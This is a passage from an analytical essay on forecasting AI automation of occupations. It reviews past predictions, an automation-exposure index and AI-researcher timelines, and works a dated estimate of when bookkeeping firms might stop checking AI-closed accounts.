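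| Prices per completed job | Around the switch | 99 cents per resolved conversation at Intercom's launch price | Weak, and mostly from customer support |
| Freelance volumes and rates | Soon after | No reliable recent series | Weak |
| Junior hiring and job advertisements | From supervised use onwards | Employment of young workers in exposed jobs 19% below their peers' | Well measured, but the cause is in dispute and false alarms are likely |
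| Total employment in the occupation | Years after | Up 4% since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against 6% overall | Well supported as a late sign |

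## Past forecasts and a worked estimate for one occupation

A forecaster still has to turn these signs into a date. People have predicted when occupations would be automated before, and several of those dates have passed. Some forecasts misjudged what machines would be able to do, and others how long employers, regulators and customers would take to use them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

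In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had machine-learning researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels, and applied it to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines might be able to do, and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Many people have nevertheless read the 47% as a prediction of obsolescence, including Gao and Huang (2026) in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*.

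Even as a forecast of what machines could do, the model got much of the order wrong. It gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, and about 1.5 million Americans still do that work. It gave mathematicians and editors about 5% and fashion designers 2%, largely because it treated originality as hard to automate. Gao and Huang's index, built after language models arrived, ranks all three among the 15 most exposed of 923 occupations.

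Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about AI's ability to read some images. In the Danish study, software caught more of the abnormal chest X-rays than the radiologists' reports had. But it could have signed off only a small share of the hospitals' chest X-rays on its own, and radiologists also read many other kinds of scan, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. The United States has more radiologists now than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images and was wrong about the timing.

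Driverless cars have the longest record of missed dates. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and in March 2018 he expected it by the end of 2019. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls that he was excited and had started covering the industry closely because he thought large-scale commercial use was near. Waymo had already run cars with an empty driver's seat, so the basic ability existed, but eight and a half years after the announcement its fleet has 4,488 cars. If Waymo meets its current growth plan and keeps up that pace, it will reach 62,000 in late 2028.

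In 2010, Lee also bet money with his fellow journalist Ryan Avent on the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, as he reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The outcome of a bet like this depends heavily on its wording, because by 2026 driverless cars were carrying paying passengers but most Americans could not hail one.

Forecasts of AI's time horizon have missed in both directions. According to a comment under tdo's post, the accelerating-growth line in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting an 8-hour 50% horizon by August 2025.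 GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and AI reached 8 hours about six months later.

Cotra then made the opposite error and forecast too low a horizon. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised that to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The best models reached about 40 hours in November, which was her original 80th percentile. At the current doubling time, that becomes 50 to 80 hours by the end of December, so her revised guess was probably too high, though by less than one doubling.

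| Forecast | What it said | What happened | Ability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk, perhaps in a decade or two | Few occupations automated after 13 years | Wrong order | No forecast made |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists in 5 to 10 years | True for some images | Partly right | Far too fast |
| Waymo's minivan deal, 2018 | Up to 62,000 cars | 4,488 cars in November 2026 | Slower to spread to new cities | Far too fast |
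| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes | Too fast | No forecast made |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow | No forecast made |

Forecasts of AI use have been off by as much as a decade, and forecasts of AI's time horizons by a year or less. Part of the difference is that Cotra looked one year ahead and Hinton up to ten. Still, a forecaster has little reason to distrust a short extrapolation of AI's ability, but a lot of reason to distrust a date for an occupation based on that extrapolation alone.

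### What forecasters expect now

The largest expert panel is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047 and that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of adoption. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the 69-year gap is mostly a sign that the answers depend on the wording. The survey also predates agents that can work for hours.

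Prediction platforms need questions that can be settled, but no statistics agency publishes the share of an occupation's output that is released without being checked. The platforms' questions therefore tend to be about benchmarks or employment. Employment would be a poor substitute because it changes years after AI begins working autonomously.

Gao and Huang's index is meant to account for the severity of failures. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them alone (0 to 3) and for how bad a failure would be (1 to 5). A fixed rule then turned each pair of ratings into a score.

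| AI's ability | Risk 1–2 (minor) | Risk 3 (moderate loss) | Risk 4 (severe lawsuits) | Risk 5 (injury or death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the score of its worst activity, and an occupation gets the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data scientists score highest at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70. Only 41 of the 923 occupations score 0.60 or more, and just over half score below 0.30. Gao and Huang define an activity's score as the chance of full automation within one to three years, but they call the index a measure of relative vulnerability and say the caps are rules of thumb.

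The caps are the weak part of the index. Driving can kill someone, so it would presumably get a 5 for risk and a score of zero however good the software was, yet Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Renewing prescriptions in Utah would hit a cap too. A better rule would let the cap rise with measured reliability, as the break-even rule does. Gao and Huang tested looser and stricter caps and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98), but this test can't reveal errors in the ratings, which came from models released in 2024. They also had 31 specialists rate 100 of the activities. Where the models disagreed about the risk, specialists with legal and management backgrounds rated it 0.35 points higher than the models did. If people with those backgrounds make the decisions, employers will keep checking AI's work for longer than the index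 suggests.

The forecasts with the shortest timelines are for AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose its AI ones. They used several methods to reach that date.

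| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in Anthropic's internal automation levels | Late 2027 |
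| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These five confirmations are not independent, because several rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on what staff say about themselves. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the largest single influence. Their forecasts also change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone in software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that nobody knows which horizon the milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. That month, even their most aggressive model put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one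 they inferred in November at under 4%.

They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast covers only ability, and the firms that employ most white-collar workers would still have to install the AI, trust it and find someone to accept the liability.

OpenAI's own targets have a better record, but they are easier to hit. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had done so. The intern is a capable assistant that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to build by March 2028 would also work under human supervision.

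### A worked estimate for bookkeepers

Suppose we want to estimate when AI would be good enough at closing small businesses' monthly accounts for a typical bookkeeping firm to stop checking its work. Assume that a competent outsider with the client's records needs two hours per client, that a review costs $24 and catches 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs $3,000 in penalties, rework and lost clients. The required reliability is then 1 − 24 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 99%.

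The estimate starts from the 50% horizon of about 40 hours that Faisal reports for the best models in November 2026. If κ is the shape of the hazard curve (1 for a constant hazard rate), H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the number of further doublings needed for 99% reliability is

6.1 / κ − log₂(H / t)

If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon is 6.1 doublings longer than the 99% horizon. Here H / t is 20, or 4.3 doublings, so 1.8 doublings remain. If κ is instead 0.6, the typical value that Ord found, 5.9 remain. METR's log-logistic curve with GPT-5's slope gives an estimate between these two.

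| Error curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings left | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 138 hours | 1.8 | 6 months (June 2027) | 13 months (December 2027) |
| Log-logistic, GPT-5's slope | 560 hours | 3.8 | 14 months (January 2028) | 27 months (February 2029) |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2,320 hours | 5.9 | 21 months (August 2028) | 41 months (April 2030) |

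The first and last dates are nearly three years apart, although every row starts from the same AI on the same day. Changing the error curve multiplies the wait by 3.3, and changing the doubling time multiplies it by 1.9.

The last row is also hard to test, because a 2,320-hour task is more than a year of full-time work. Lee reports that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at such a task would cost at least $116,000. Cotra doubts that tasks of that length mean much, because people nearly always split a project of many months into pieces of a few weeks. If agents learn to split projects up well, their measured horizon could jump even if they got no better at preparing a two-hour set of accounts.

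The starting point is shaky as well. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Opus 4.6's estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or to 20, a range worth nearly five months. The step from software to bookkeeping matters more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields such as self-driving and computer use, often with less detailed data than for software, and a forecaster can't assume that bookkeeping matches software. If AI's horizon on real accounts is 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, the gap Naam found inside OpenAI, the wait grows by five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace. (He found a gap of 41 times at Google.)

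### Adding the lag

A typical firm won't stop checking as soon as AI reaches 99% reliability, because it won't know yet. By the rule of three, it needs 300 clean sets of accounts in a row to be confident that the AI fails less than 1% of the time. A firm with 50 clients needs six months to check that many, and it has an even chance of getting 300 clean sets in a row only once the failure rate falls to about 0.25%. Getting from 1% to 0.25% takes two more halvings, or about a year with κ at 0.6 and the faster doubling time.

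A supplier that sells accounting software to thousands of firms could measure the failure rate within days and publish it, or guarantee the work, so the lag depends a lot on who holds the records. The lag has varied widely in past cases. Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of chats within a month of its launch, while Waymo took nearly three years to go from testing cars with an empty driver's seat to offering the public a driverless service. In most places, bookkeepers need no government licence to close a client's accounts, which removes the slowest kind of delay, although a lender or a client's contract may still require a named person.

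With a 12-month lag, the Weibull curve and the faster doubling time, the estimate is 33 months, or August 2029. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Months until a typical firm stops checking | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33 | August 2029 |
| Error curve | κ = 0.6 | Constant hazard rate | 18 | June 2028 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 53 | April 2031 |
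| Starting horizon | 40 hours | 1.2 hours | 51 | February 2031 |
| Required reliability | 99% | 99.9% | 53 | April 2031 |
| Lag | 12 months | 3 months | 24 | November 2028 |
| Lag | 12 months | 36 months | 57 | August 2031 |

The error curve matters most because it changes the effect of the other rows, even though some of them move the date further. Raising the required reliability to 99.9% adds 20 months with κ at 0.6 but only 12 with a constant hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, AI is six months from being good enough, and the lag makes up most of the estimate. A forecaster should then study contracts, insurance and accounting software instead of benchmarks.

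### Going around the error curve

A forecaster can avoid the dispute about curves by testing AI twice on the occupation's own tasks. The time left is the halving time of the failure rate multiplied by log₂(failure rate / tolerable failure rate). Suppose a firm has AI close 200 sets of past accounts. With a 40-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate implies about 7 failures and the Weibull curve about 22. If the firm sees 22, and a new model fails on 11 six months later, failures are halving every six months. At that rate, falling from 11% to a tolerable 1% takes about three and a half halvings, or 21 months from the first test. This estimate matches the Weibull row but doesn't require a horizon or a value for κ.

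The closest real data of this kind come from OpenAI, whose agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If the odds of failure keep falling at that pace, success reaches 99% in about 32 months. If the hazard falls at a steady rate instead, it takes 48 months. Both are slower than most of the table of horizons suggests. The constant-hazard calculation also implies that horizons in OpenAI's real work double about every 7.6 months, much closer to the old METR pace than to the new one. Bookkeeping could progress faster, because research requests are messier than monthly accounts and some may be impossible. But using a 3.6-month doubling time for an office occupation requires a reason to think its work resembles a benchmark.

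### How new readings should move the date

The shifts below are from the 33-month estimate.

| New reading | What it changes | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The best models' 50% horizon is twice what the trend predicted | Starting horizon | 4 months earlier |
| Horizons now double every 5 months | Doubling time | 8 months later |
| The 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon, up from about a seventh | κ rises to about 1 | 15 months earlier |
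| The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon | κ falls to about 0.49 | 8 months later |
| AI fails on 60 of 200 past sets of accounts, not 22 | Starting horizon for bookkeeping | 10 months later |
| Planted errors reveal that reviewers catch 40% of mistakes, not 80% | Tolerable failure rate doubles | 6 months earlier |
| An insurer covers errors for $15 per set of accounts | Expected failure rate is already below 0.5% | Up to 21 months earlier |
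| Large lenders start to require a named person's signature | Lag | Later by however long that rule lasts |

A forecaster shouldn't simply add these up, because a longer horizon and a better result on past accounts often measure the same improvement. When they do, the result on the accounts should take precedence. Some news should hardly change the forecast date. A record mathematics score is weak evidence that AI can spot a loan that a client has recorded as income, and an employer that announces staff cuts may still be using AI under supervision.

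Nguyen and Fithian's warning about tasks longer than those they studied is a reason to recalculate often, because a doubling from 500 to 1,000 hours could take much more or much less progress than one from 20 to 40.

### Telling a jump from a slope

The date for a typical firm doesn't determine how quickly the rest follow. Suppose bookkeeping firms tolerate failure rates between 0.3% and 3%. The earlier formula then gives a rise in autonomous use from 10% to 90% of accounts in about 10 months, assuming a constant hazard rate and the faster doubling time. The same rise takes 16 months if κ is 0.6, and 31 months if horizons also double every seven months.

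If every firm has the same lag, the whole changeover happens later but takes no longer. Lags spread evenly between 3 and 36 months would make it take about 26 months, even if AI became reliable enough for every firm on the same day.

Before a jump to autonomous work, a forecaster would see failures on the occupation's own tasks halving every six months or faster, at firms with similar costs of error. Most firms would use the same few accounting packages, so one software update could let thousands of them stop reviewing the AI's work. Reviewers would be correcting almost nothing, yet nearly every firm would still be reviewing because they were waiting for the same guarantee or the same change in an insurance policy.

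A gradual shift would show different signs well in advance. Firms would first let AI close the books for their simplest clients unchecked, while still checking its work for the others. The failure rate would stall at a few per cent, perhaps because the AI couldn't know what a client had agreed by phone. Some firms would stop checking years before others, with no common obstacle holding the rest back.

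The last test is the share of accounts that go out unchecked. On a logistic curve, the share takes a little over half as long to rise from 1% to 10% as it does to make the changeover from 10% to 90%. If the first rise takes five months, the changeover will take about nine, and if it takes 17, the changeover will take about 31. Surveys need to be frequent enough to catch the rise. With a 10-month changeover, a yearly survey could find 1% of accounts going out unchecked one November and about two-thirds the next. With a 31-month changeover, the second survey would find about 5%.
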